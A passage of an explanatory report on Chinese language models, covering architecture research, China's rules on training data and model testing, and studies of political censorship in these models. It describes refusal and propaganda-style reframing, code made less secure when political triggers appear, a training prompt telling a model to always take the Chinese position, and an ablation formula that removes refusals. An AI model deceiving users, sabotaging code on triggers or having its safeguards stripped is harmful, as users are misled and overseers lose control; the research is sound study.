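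OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable details of their closed models. We don't know whether Claude or GPT uses Muon, sparse attention or something better, and their developers can read every Chinese report. The designs in the table are typical of the Chinese models that outsiders can inspect, but Western models may use them too. The few clues suggest some overlap. DeepSeek-V4 lets an attention head give almost no weight to any token, a technique that DeepSeek credits partly to OpenAI. According to Raschka, K3 compresses what it sends to its experts in much the same way as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

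### Experiments that change only the method

The best evidence on whether design affects behavior comes from experiments that train small models on identical text and change only one thing. Comparing Kimi with Claude can't isolate the effect of design, because the two also differ in data and post-training. For the same reason, the finding that models with similar architectures tend to share errors doesn't show that the architecture causes those errors.

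*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) trained models on facts about invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Models trained with the Muon and Adam optimizers did about equally well on people who appeared often, but the Muon-trained models did much better on people who appeared rarely. So the optimizer affects what a model knows, and would change which questions it gets wrong. The experiment didn't test whether Muon-trained and Adam-trained models have fewer mistakes in common.

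Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, used the Muon and Adam optimizers to train GPT-2-sized models (124 million and 354 million parameters) on text from FineWeb. They kept the data, architecture and amount of training the same and tuned each optimizer's settings separately. The Muon models were better at predicting text with typing errors and, after fine-tuning, at predicting example answers. In the smaller model, the internal representations spread over about 16 independent directions with Muon and 11 with Adam. Since Muon learns faster, some of its advantage may come from being further along after the same amount of training. The researchers also proved, but only for a simple one-layer model, that Muon separates the right answer from the wrong ones more widely than Adam at equal loss.

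Muon doesn't always outperform Adam. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) tested both on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Muon quickly passed 90% accuracy, but Adam later overtook it.

The next table separates what these choices do to cost from what they do to quality.

| Choice | Cost, memory and speed | Quality and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
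| One expert in 48 instead of one in eight | 41% less computing for the same loss | Lower loss for the same computing |
| Twice as many attention heads | 83% more computing to run at 128,000 tokens | Loss 0.5–1.2% lower |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attention | 27% of V3.2's computing per token at a million tokens | Unclear, since V4 also had new data |
| Attention Residuals | 4% more to train, 2% more to run | Slightly better |
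| Muon instead of Adam | Nearly twice as fast to train | Better on rare facts and misspelt text, in small models |

The second row comes from Moonshot's tests for K2. Moonshot gave K2 half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3 because the extra heads would have required far more computation on long tasks than their benefit justified. Most of the choices in the table have similar engineering reasons.

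Two training runs with the same data and design still produce different models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point. Their predictions became more alike for frequent words and for function words such as "the". For other words, they could end up less alike than before training. A difference between models with different designs is therefore weak evidence that design matters, unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same design.

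### Similar representations, different answers

Some researchers expect design to matter less as models grow. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained in different ways represent the world more similarly as they get larger. If this were true of everything a model does, Chinese and Western models would end up behaving alike even if their developers designed and trained them differently.

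Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested how far the similarity goes. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2.5. For each model they recorded the numbers inside the network at each layer. With one row per problem, this gives a matrix *X* for one model and *Y* for another. After centring both, they calculated

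CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA (centered kernel alignment) is 1 if the two models arrange the problems in the same pattern, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

In the earlier layers, before a model's internal state indicated whether it would answer correctly, the average similarity between models' internal representations (measured by CKA) was 0.875. In the later layers it was 0.274. The models thus processed a question similarly at first but differently as they worked towards an answer. They were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), though the reverse was true in mathematics. Pairs that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906), so a high CKA is a poor sign that two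 models will make the same mistake.

Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612 in the same comparison. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from the shared basic architecture, and training makes models less similar. The exact values are less certain, because CKA can be too high when there are few examples and many numbers per example, and each difficulty group here had only about 200 problems, with thousands of numbers for each one. The contrast between hard and easy problems is more reliable because the groups were similar in size. The models differed in training data as well as design, and the averages cover all pairs, so they don't show whether a Chinese and a Western model differ more than two Western ones.

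KDA departs further from the standard architecture than anything in that study, since it replaces most of the cache with a table that the model updates as it reads. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) found that two older designs of this kind, which carry a fixed-size memory, can still represent grammar and other linguistic features much as standard models do. Models from the same family and generation resembled each other most.

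### Does design affect dispositions?

None of these experiments measured flattery, cheating, deference to authority or willingness to cause harm. The limited evidence available suggests that training data and rewards are the main influence on these behaviors. For example, Tang and Yen's two Qwen teacher models had the same architecture and pretraining but differed sharply in how readily they accepted harm. Granite, which has a different architecture, picked up much of that difference when trained on their answers.

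The developers' explanations are consistent with this. Moonshot warns in *Kimi K3* that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. It attributes this to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training, not to KDA or Muon, though it reports no experiment to show this. DeepSeek says that post-training for V4.1-Flash introduced no new algorithms and that all the substantial changes were in the data and tasks.

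Design could still affect behaviour indirectly. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a long job never to delete files. Hours later, an indexer that passes on only 512 entries might leave out that instruction, and the agent might delete a file it would have kept with full attention. The cause would be the missing instruction rather than a greater disposition to delete files. Moonshot published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro, which replaces full attention with sparse attention in 24 layers. Comparing the two models would not isolate the effect of that change, because Moonshot also gave K3.1 Pro much more post-training.

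To test fairly whether design affects behavior, researchers could train several small models of each design on the same text, from different random starts, and stop training each one when it reaches the same loss. They could then give all the models identical post-training and compare how they behave when a task goes wrong or a user pushes back on a correct answer.

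## What does Chinese law require of training data and outputs?

Chinese rules require developers to screen a model's training data, test its answers, file the service with the internet regulator and monitor it after launch. Most of these duties apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. The tests probably shape the model most, because a developer can't pass the main test by adding a filter to the finished service.

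### The rules and their legal force

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI services in July 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has a translation of these *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or spreads obscenity or false information. They must also guard against discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms. Article 7 requires lawful sources for both data and base models, and Article 9 makes providers responsible for what their services produce.

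The numerical limits come from technical standards drawn up by a national committee, TC260, rather than from the Measures. TC260 released the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers that have to meet the current standard, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped to draft it.

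The "T" in the standard's name means it is recommended rather than mandatory. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a law-firm overview, recommended standards are not legally enforceable, but regulators often use them to judge whether a company complies with the law. A developer that ignored this standard would probably have trouble with its filing. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

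### Screening the training data

The current standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. "Illegal and unhealthy information" in training data mainly means the first 29 risks.

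Before collecting data from a source, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the data again and must not train on it if it exceeds the same limit.

How strict this is depends on what counts as a source, which can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset. If a developer treats each website as a source, a dissident news site would probably fail, and the developer would lose all of the site's pages, including the harmless ones. If the developer treats a collection like Nemotron-CC as one source, the same pages would make almost no difference to the collection's total.

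The developer must then filter all the remaining data using keywords, classifiers, human checks or other methods. The standard's appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly, including at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The table gives the main limits.

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Limit | Place in the standard |
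|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Random, no set size | Reject if over 5% is illegal or unhealthy | Main text |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
| The model's answers, checked by people and again by software | At least 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% acceptable | Main text |
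| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% | Appendix |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% | Appendix |

The 2024 version listed all these pass rates in its main text as requirements. The numbers haven't changed, but most are now in the appendix, which is "for reference" and so has a weaker formal status.

Developers are supposed to remove all prohibited material, but an assessor who follows the appendix would pass a corpus that still contained a great deal of it. If 5% of a source's documents are unacceptable, the source only just qualifies, and the filter has to remove only about a fifth of those documents for 96% of the remaining documents to be acceptable. If the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 had only just met the 96% threshold, about 1.4 trillion of them could have come from unacceptable documents, assuming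 that these were of average length.

The standard also allows foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A developer that uses it must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no quota. The 2024 version barred training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Taken literally, that could have ruled out Wikipedia, which China blocks. The current standard has no such clause.

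### Testing the model's answers

For the main test, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks and every language the service supports. It should update the bank at least monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions and count an answer as acceptable if it contains none of the risks.

The 90% limit applies to "original content that is directly output by the model", before any further processing. A filter that deletes bad answers therefore can't make a failing model pass. A hidden instruction might, because it changes what the model writes. But the standard also requires developers to make safety one of the main measures of success during training. It suggests fine-tuning on safety examples, each approved by a reviewer.

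A model could pass this test and still be unreliable on politics. The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 in all. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes only that minimum, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 200 of them. A model that got half of those wrong and everything else right would score 90%. The CAC may well be stricter in practice, and Article 19 of the Measures lets inspectors demand explanations of a model's training data and algorithms.

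Two further banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 285 of a sample of 300. The other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, and it may refuse no more than 15 of a sample of 300.

The model therefore has to discuss China's political system without producing prohibited content, and a developer can't comply by making it avoid the subject of China. Keyword filters can only block answers, so this requirement gives developers a reason to train the model in what to say as well as what to refuse.

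### Filing and monitoring

Under Article 17 of the Measures, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its service if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That presumably includes any popular chatbot. According to the Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the company applies to its provincial internet office, which passes the application to the CAC, and the CAC publishes a filing number for each approved service. Apps that simply call an already filed model need only register locally.

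By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or features had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025). The filing figures count services, not separate model lineages.

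App stores help enforce the filing requirements. Apple has begun collecting filing details for AI apps in mainland China, and developers of existing apps have until 31 January 2027 to supply them (TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026)). The CAC can also take down services that have not filed, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In April 2026 the CAC launched a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, whose targets included missing filings and poor control of training data.

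After launch, providers must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The 2024 version set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but providers now choose their own. They must also employ staff to follow policy changes and public complaints, and reassess the model after important updates. If a provider discovers illegal output, for example through a complaint, Article 14 of the Measures requires it to stop the output, report it and correct the problem, which can involve further training that changes the model's weights.

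### Foreign base models

The 2024 version required providers that built their services on another company's base model to use a filed one. The current standard omits this rule, but much of its effect remains. The registration route is only for apps that call a filed model, and apps already on the market must display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use.

Foreign developers can't easily make the algorithm filing that China requires. According to *AI Trends For 2026*, a law firm briefing from MoFo Tech, Chinese law does not expressly ban foreign AI services, but a China-based entity must submit the filing, and foreign companies face strict rules on local data storage and content moderation. Apps that relied on foreign models came under pressure even before the Measures took effect. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services,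 as Xie and Zhao (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, reported in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

These rules give Chinese companies a strong reason to build public services on Qwen or DeepSeek rather than Llama. They are less clear about whether a company can retrain Llama heavily and file the result as its own model, because neither version of the standard defines how much retraining makes a model new.

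The rules also do little to prevent distillation. A Chinese laboratory that trains on Claude's answers is using foreign training data, not a foreign base model, so the data must pass the content checks but Claude needs no filing. If the laboratory obtained the answers through fraudulent accounts, the requirement for lawful sources could still be a problem. In practice, the rules restrict dependence on Western weights much more than on Western outputs.

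### Services and weights outside China

The Measures do not apply to research, development or internal use that doesn't serve the mainland public. This exemption greatly reduces developers' legal burden while they build a model, according to Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), also of Han Kun, in *平衡与发展*. The same wording excludes a Moonshot service offered only to customers in Germany, or an American company that runs Kimi's downloaded weights for Americans. Programming interfaces count as services, so the Measures cover one that Moonshot offers to the public in China. If a foreign company's service reaches China and breaks the rules, Article 20 allows the authorities to block it.

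A developer could therefore train one version of a model for China and a less restricted one for export. It would then have to train, test and maintain two models, so many developers will presumably prefer to release one. The model released abroad then keeps the effects of any training used to pass the Chinese tests, while the keyword filters and account suspensions remain part of the Chinese service. The standard does require models that run on a user's device, such as a phone, to come with a keyword filter that updates over the internet, but someone who downloads only the weights from Hugging Face doesn't get that filter.

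### Labels, companions and agents

Since September 2025, AI-generated content in China has had to carry a label that users can see and another hidden in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label. The technical standard for these labels, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. The labels don't change what a model writes, but they could help developers keep AI-written text out of later training data. The hidden label is easily lost, for example when someone copies a paragraph into a new page.

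Some rules introduced in 2026 deal more directly with how AI systems behave. Since July, providers of AI companions have had to avoid flattering users excessively, making them emotionally dependent or manipulating their decisions. These rules do not cover customer-service bots or learning assistants. In May, three government bodies published non-binding policy guidance on AI agents. It calls for users to keep ultimate control over key decisions and for clear limits on what an agent may decide alone.

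Ethics rules that took effect in March apply to research and development as well as public services. They require outside experts to review models that can mobilise public opinion or influence social values. A laboratory might therefore need a review even for a model it intends only for export.

More changes may follow. In July the CAC published a revised draft of its general rules for internet services that adds a section on AI. The draft would bar companies from forcing AI services on users or using algorithms to evade supervision, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 also calls for faster work on a comprehensive AI law.

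### Legal limits on Western developers

Western developers face legal limits too. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content and to respect copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining. EU privacy law restricts the use of personal data. These rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so Chinese and Western developers have some of the same legal reasons to leave out the same text. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A company could comply by selling the government a special version, though it might find it simpler to adjust the model it sells to everyone. Neither the EU nor the US requires developers to test a chatbot for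 political loyalty before launch.

### How deeply the rules can shape a model

| Rule | Where it acts | Does it affect downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Source limits and data filtering | All training data | Yes, through what the model did not read |
| 90% pass rate and refusal tests | Mainly post-training | Yes, though others can retrain the model |
| Checks on users' input and keyword filters | The running service | No |
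| Labels | Finished output | No |
| Companion rules | Post-training and product design | Possibly |

Data screening could have the deepest effect, because a model can't recall an event that its training text never mentions. In practice, screening is more likely to make some accounts rarer than to remove the knowledge. Removing every mention of a well-known event from trillions of tokens is very hard, and the limits don't require it. English reference works and news archives also cover events described on banned Chinese pages, often in documents that a keyword list would miss.

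The answer tests give developers a more direct reason to change a model's behaviour, but mostly on particular topics. Only three of the 31 risks specifically concern the state: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. Two others, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, are vague enough to cover much more. Western developers also train their models to avoid many of the remaining risks, such as racial discrimination, obscenity and invasion of privacy. Much of what Chinese law requires should therefore make Chinese and Western models more alike.

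The standard has no test of whether a coding agent cheats or admits failure. The ban on excessive flattery comes closer to regulating a model's general tendencies. If a developer complied by retraining the model behind its companion app, the change could carry over to other products built on the same model.

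## How deep do the political restrictions in Chinese models go?

Developers have trained political restrictions into the weights of many Chinese models, so the restrictions remain when someone downloads a model and runs it without the company's filters. But the withheld information is usually still in the weights, and the restrictions mostly apply to questions about China. The best-known evidence that the restrictions also harm unrelated work is a 2025 finding about DeepSeek's code, and an attempt to replicate it failed.

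### Refusals by model

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, most from 2023. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, a forerunner of Z.ai's GLM models, 10%. No Llama or GPT model refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between the Chinese models and the Llama and GPT models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weakness can't explain all of it.

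Later models vary widely. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared how models answered 32 questions on subjects restricted in China and 32 matching questions about other countries. The study paired the Tiananmen killings, for example, with the 1970 killings at Kent State University in Ohio. Of the 38 models with usable results, Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had the largest gaps, each censoring the Chinese subjects more often by 74 percentage points. The gap was 21 points for a model from Meituan, 9 for Kimi K2, zero for a MiniMax model and −3 for a version of DeepSeek-V3. An earlier round with only eight questions had put Kimi K2's gap at 88 points, so small tests of this kind are not very reliable.

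Most Western models showed little or no gap, but Amazon's Nova had a 38-point gap. Writer's Palmyra, whose one-word answers closely resemble Qwen3's, had a gap of between 10 and 20 points. Its gap would fit a model built on Qwen's weights, but Nova's is larger, and Nova has no known Chinese base.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, included 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but 18% of requests involving the critical claims, a drop of 78 points. The drop was 55 points for V4-Pro and less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models tested.

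### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Some restrictions exist only in the developer's service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's API in early 2025 with 646 sensitive topics in Chinese, and for some of them the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A filter in the service most likely also interrupted an agent described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). The agent was summarising research on DeepSeek-R1's censorship when its reply broke off in mid-sentence, followed by a stock refusal in Chinese and then "An unknown error occurred".

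Other restrictions are in the weights. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights itself, with no outside filter. When the instructions mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of requests for ordinary computer code. It often planned the program in detail in its reasoning trace, then replied only that it couldn't help.

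*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It found that R1's answers on Chinese political topics differed from those of a mostly Western group of models, but that a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service, AWS, showed no such difference. Neither version stood out on American politics. A user therefore can't predict a model's answers from its name alone. If AWS ran the same weights, it may have formatted the questions differently, which can change how much a model reveals.

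### Requests to organise other people

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what triggers a refusal. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, changing one feature at a time. The user wanted either to organise other people or only to research and write alone. The activity supported or opposed the government, and took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented town. The researchers tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

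| Request (in English) | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by US models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| Set in an invented town | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Research or writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |

Asking for help with collective action raised the refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points in the Chinese models and 14.5 in the American ones. Even when the activity supported the government, the Chinese models' refusal rate rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. The American models' rate rose by about 7 points for pro-government activity and 22 for anti-government activity. Nearly all the American refusals concerned China, perhaps because organising a protest there could endanger the user.

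This pattern resembles Chinese internet censorship, which earlier research found targets collective action more than criticism. But the Chinese models restrict criticism too, refusing 42% of requests that opposed the government without organising anyone. In a separate test, three of them correctly labelled 95.2% of such requests as not mobilising anyone, so they could recognise the distinction without acting on it.

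Comparing one model's answers about different countries gives stronger evidence than comparing Chinese models with Western ones. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones and found that the Chinese models' extra reluctance on politics was 18.4 points, but this gap disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Kimi's own answers differed by country. It gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities and suggested official channels.

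In Chinese, the effect of organising others was almost the same, at 29.2 points. The gap between requests set in China and abroad was much smaller, partly because the models more often deflected without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

### The same question in two languages

Frank also tested eight smaller models in English and Chinese. A Gemini model rated the slant of the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

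| Model, from least to most slanted | Slant in Chinese, leaving out refusals | Refused in Chinese | Refused in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 1.08 | 18.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1.83 | 18.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 3.54 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GLM-Z1 | 3.75 | 18.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.33 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.83 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | 5.00 | 0% | 0%, but slanted |

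By Frank's count, six of the eight models answered factually in English but refused or slanted answers in Chinese. The two Qwen3.5 models slanted their answers in both languages. GLM-Z1 showed the clearest difference between languages. It answered all 32 English questions accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, so it plainly had the knowledge. But in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

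Only 16 of the questions were in Chinese, so 18.8% is three refusals. The Chinese questions were also all accusatory or provocative, while the English set included neutral ones, which may explain part of Qwen3-8B's increase. One of the six models, Phi-4, is American. It refused only the harsher wordings, whereas the Chinese models that refused also refused neutral wordings.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the language effect in both groups in a much larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They ran 21,708 trials on seven Chinese and two Western models that read images as well as text. They looked for "state-aligned framing", which means advancing the Chinese government's account, for instance by calling a detention centre in Xinjiang a vocational school.

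The Chinese models gave the official account in 12.89% of trials and the Western ones, from Meta and Mistral, in 3.98%. Switching from English to Chinese raised the rate from 7.1% to 18.7% in the Chinese models and from 1.6% to 6.4% in the Western ones. A Western model questioned in Chinese was almost as likely to give the official account as a Chinese model questioned in English. Official writing in Chinese web text could explain much of the language effect, since Western developers had little reason to train their models to behave this way.

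The gap between the two groups is less certain. The Chinese models' rate was 3.2 times the Western one according to the main AI judge, but about 1.6 times according to both a second judge and a panel of human raters. With only two Western models, the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. As censorship would predict, the gap in percentage points was wider on sensitive images (18.4% for Chinese models and 5.9% for Western ones) than on harmless ones (3.5% and 0.4%).

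### From refusing to reframing

Newer Qwen models refuse less than older ones but repeat the official account more often, as Yang and colleagues found across four generations.

| Model | Refused | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Frank found a similar change in text. Refusals fell from 25% in Qwen3-8B to zero in the two Qwen3.5 models, while the slant score rose from 4.83 to the maximum of 5. The models differ in size and design as well as age, and both series come from Alibaba, so the change may not reflect a trend across Chinese developers. But the official limit on refusing legitimate questions about China gives all of these developers a reason to change in the same direction.

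*Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes a method that a developer could use to train a model to reframe hostile questions about China. One model writes the questions, a second answers them, and a third criticises the answers. The second model's prompt tells it to "always adhere to the Chinese position" and answer positively. Training on such answers would teach a model what to say about China, rather than when to refuse. There is no evidence that a leading laboratory has used this method.

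Reframing is harder to detect than refusal because the user gets a fluent answer with no sign that anything is missing. One model described tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a military parade. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals in Yang and colleagues' data but only 4.6% of the reframed answers. Users can no longer rely on short answers as a warning either, since the typical answer grew from 203 characters in Qwen2-VL to 806 in Qwen3.5.

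AI judges find more of these answers, but they miss some and wrongly flag others. Yang and colleagues' main judge caught only 44% of the cases that most human raters identified. Frank's judge labelled 43 answers evasive, but a human agreed about only 14. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. Tests that count only refusals would rate the newest Qwen models as the least censored.

### Recognising a topic and choosing a response

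Frank looked inside the models to separate recognising that a topic is sensitive from choosing how to respond, a learned step that the paper calls routing. To study recognition, Frank recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as it read 24 sensitive questions and 24 ordinary ones. Frank then tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could use these numbers to tell the two groups apart.

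The probe separated the political questions from the others perfectly in all nine models. It also perfectly separated food from technology, and even groups chosen at random. With about 4,000 numbers per question and only 48 questions, a probe can separate almost any two groups, so the perfect scores mean little. Frank therefore trained it on five political topics and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer it was right 94–100% of the time, compared with about half the time for random groups. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, so a model can recognise these topics without any Chinese political training. 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B also recognised them but never refused in English and rarely in Chinese.

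To test the second step, Frank altered the signal while the model was answering. Let *h* be the internal state and *v* the average difference between sensitive and ordinary questions, scaled to length 1. The change, called ablation, is

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h* · *v*)*v*.

The strength of the signal goes from *h* · *v* to (1 − *α*)(*h* · *v*), so setting *α* to 1 would remove it. Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. Refusals disappeared at 8, which is a much more forceful intervention than deletion because it reverses the signal and makes it seven times as strong.

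Frank reports that ablation ended refusals in all four models tested, and that GLM-4, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and Phi-4-mini then mostly answered accurately. But these three models had seldom refused before ablation, and their answers improved only slightly. Human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before ablation and 17 after it, while evasive answers fell from six to four. The DeepSeek model is a 7-billion-parameter student built on Qwen's weights, so its results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's main models.

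Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but it named the wrong event in 39% of its answers, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores its knowledge of the events together with the restriction. The strength of the intervention may have contributed to these errors, though applying the same treatment to a signal for harmful requests produced no wrong events.

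The signal Frank found in Qwen3-8B had almost nothing in common with the one in GLM-4, and applying it to GLM-4 barely changed that model's refusals. Alibaba and Zhipu seem to have separately trained similar restrictions into their models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also found an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, using a search that did not specify what to look for.

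### What the models still know

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) measured how much Qwen3 models know about subjects they are restricted from discussing. The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3-32B usually answered badly but sometimes answered correctly, and listed more than 1,500 relevant facts. Over ten attempts at each question, a smaller Qwen3 model gave 26% of the facts. After further training on general examples of honesty unrelated to the restricted subjects, it gave 73%. The training couldn't have taught it the additional facts, so it must have known them already.

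The models could also recognise their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues presented the answers as another model's work, the Qwen models judged them nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did. Simple prompt changes made DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and the large Qwen3.5 much more truthful. These results are strong evidence that the restrictions mainly suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

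Removing a restriction doesn't seem to reveal a hostile model underneath. *Refusal Steering* (2025) adjusted the internal state of Qwen3-Next-80B so that it stopped refusing, and the model then gave a balanced answer about what young Chinese people think of their political system. This is only one example, but it is what we would expect if the model had complied only superficially.

The restrictions are still hard to remove completely. None of the methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried eliminated false answers. Other developers have released retrained "decensored" versions of Chinese models, the best known being R1 1776, based on DeepSeek-R1. Casademunt and colleagues cite research that found that refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions persisted even in such versions.

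Further training can also strengthen a restriction. Training on ordinary chat examples made the Qwen models more truthful, but training on DeepSeek's replies to the same questions made them less truthful. Distilling a Chinese model could therefore transfer some of its censorship to the new model, even if the training conversations have nothing to do with politics.

### Side effects on unrelated work

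CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when some politically sensitive details were added to the prompt, which is the main challenge to the view that the restrictions are superficial. The company gave R1 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for. Without these details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the code was said to be for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. In a separate test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group without any working login protection, while its site for a football fan club had less severe flaws.

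The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from 250 programs, five for each task, and 68 of the programs were flawed. If the 19% also comes from 250 programs, and each program counts as an independent trial, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, so a few such gaps should appear even if the details had no effect. The company also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which are better evidence than the result for one combination.

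CrowdStrike suggests that political training taught R1 to associate these names with bad things, and that this association affected its code. It did not test this explanation. If it is right, a less censored model should show a weaker bias. But CrowdStrike saw the same bias, often stronger, in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, even though Casademunt and colleagues found that this model told far fewer political falsehoods than R1.

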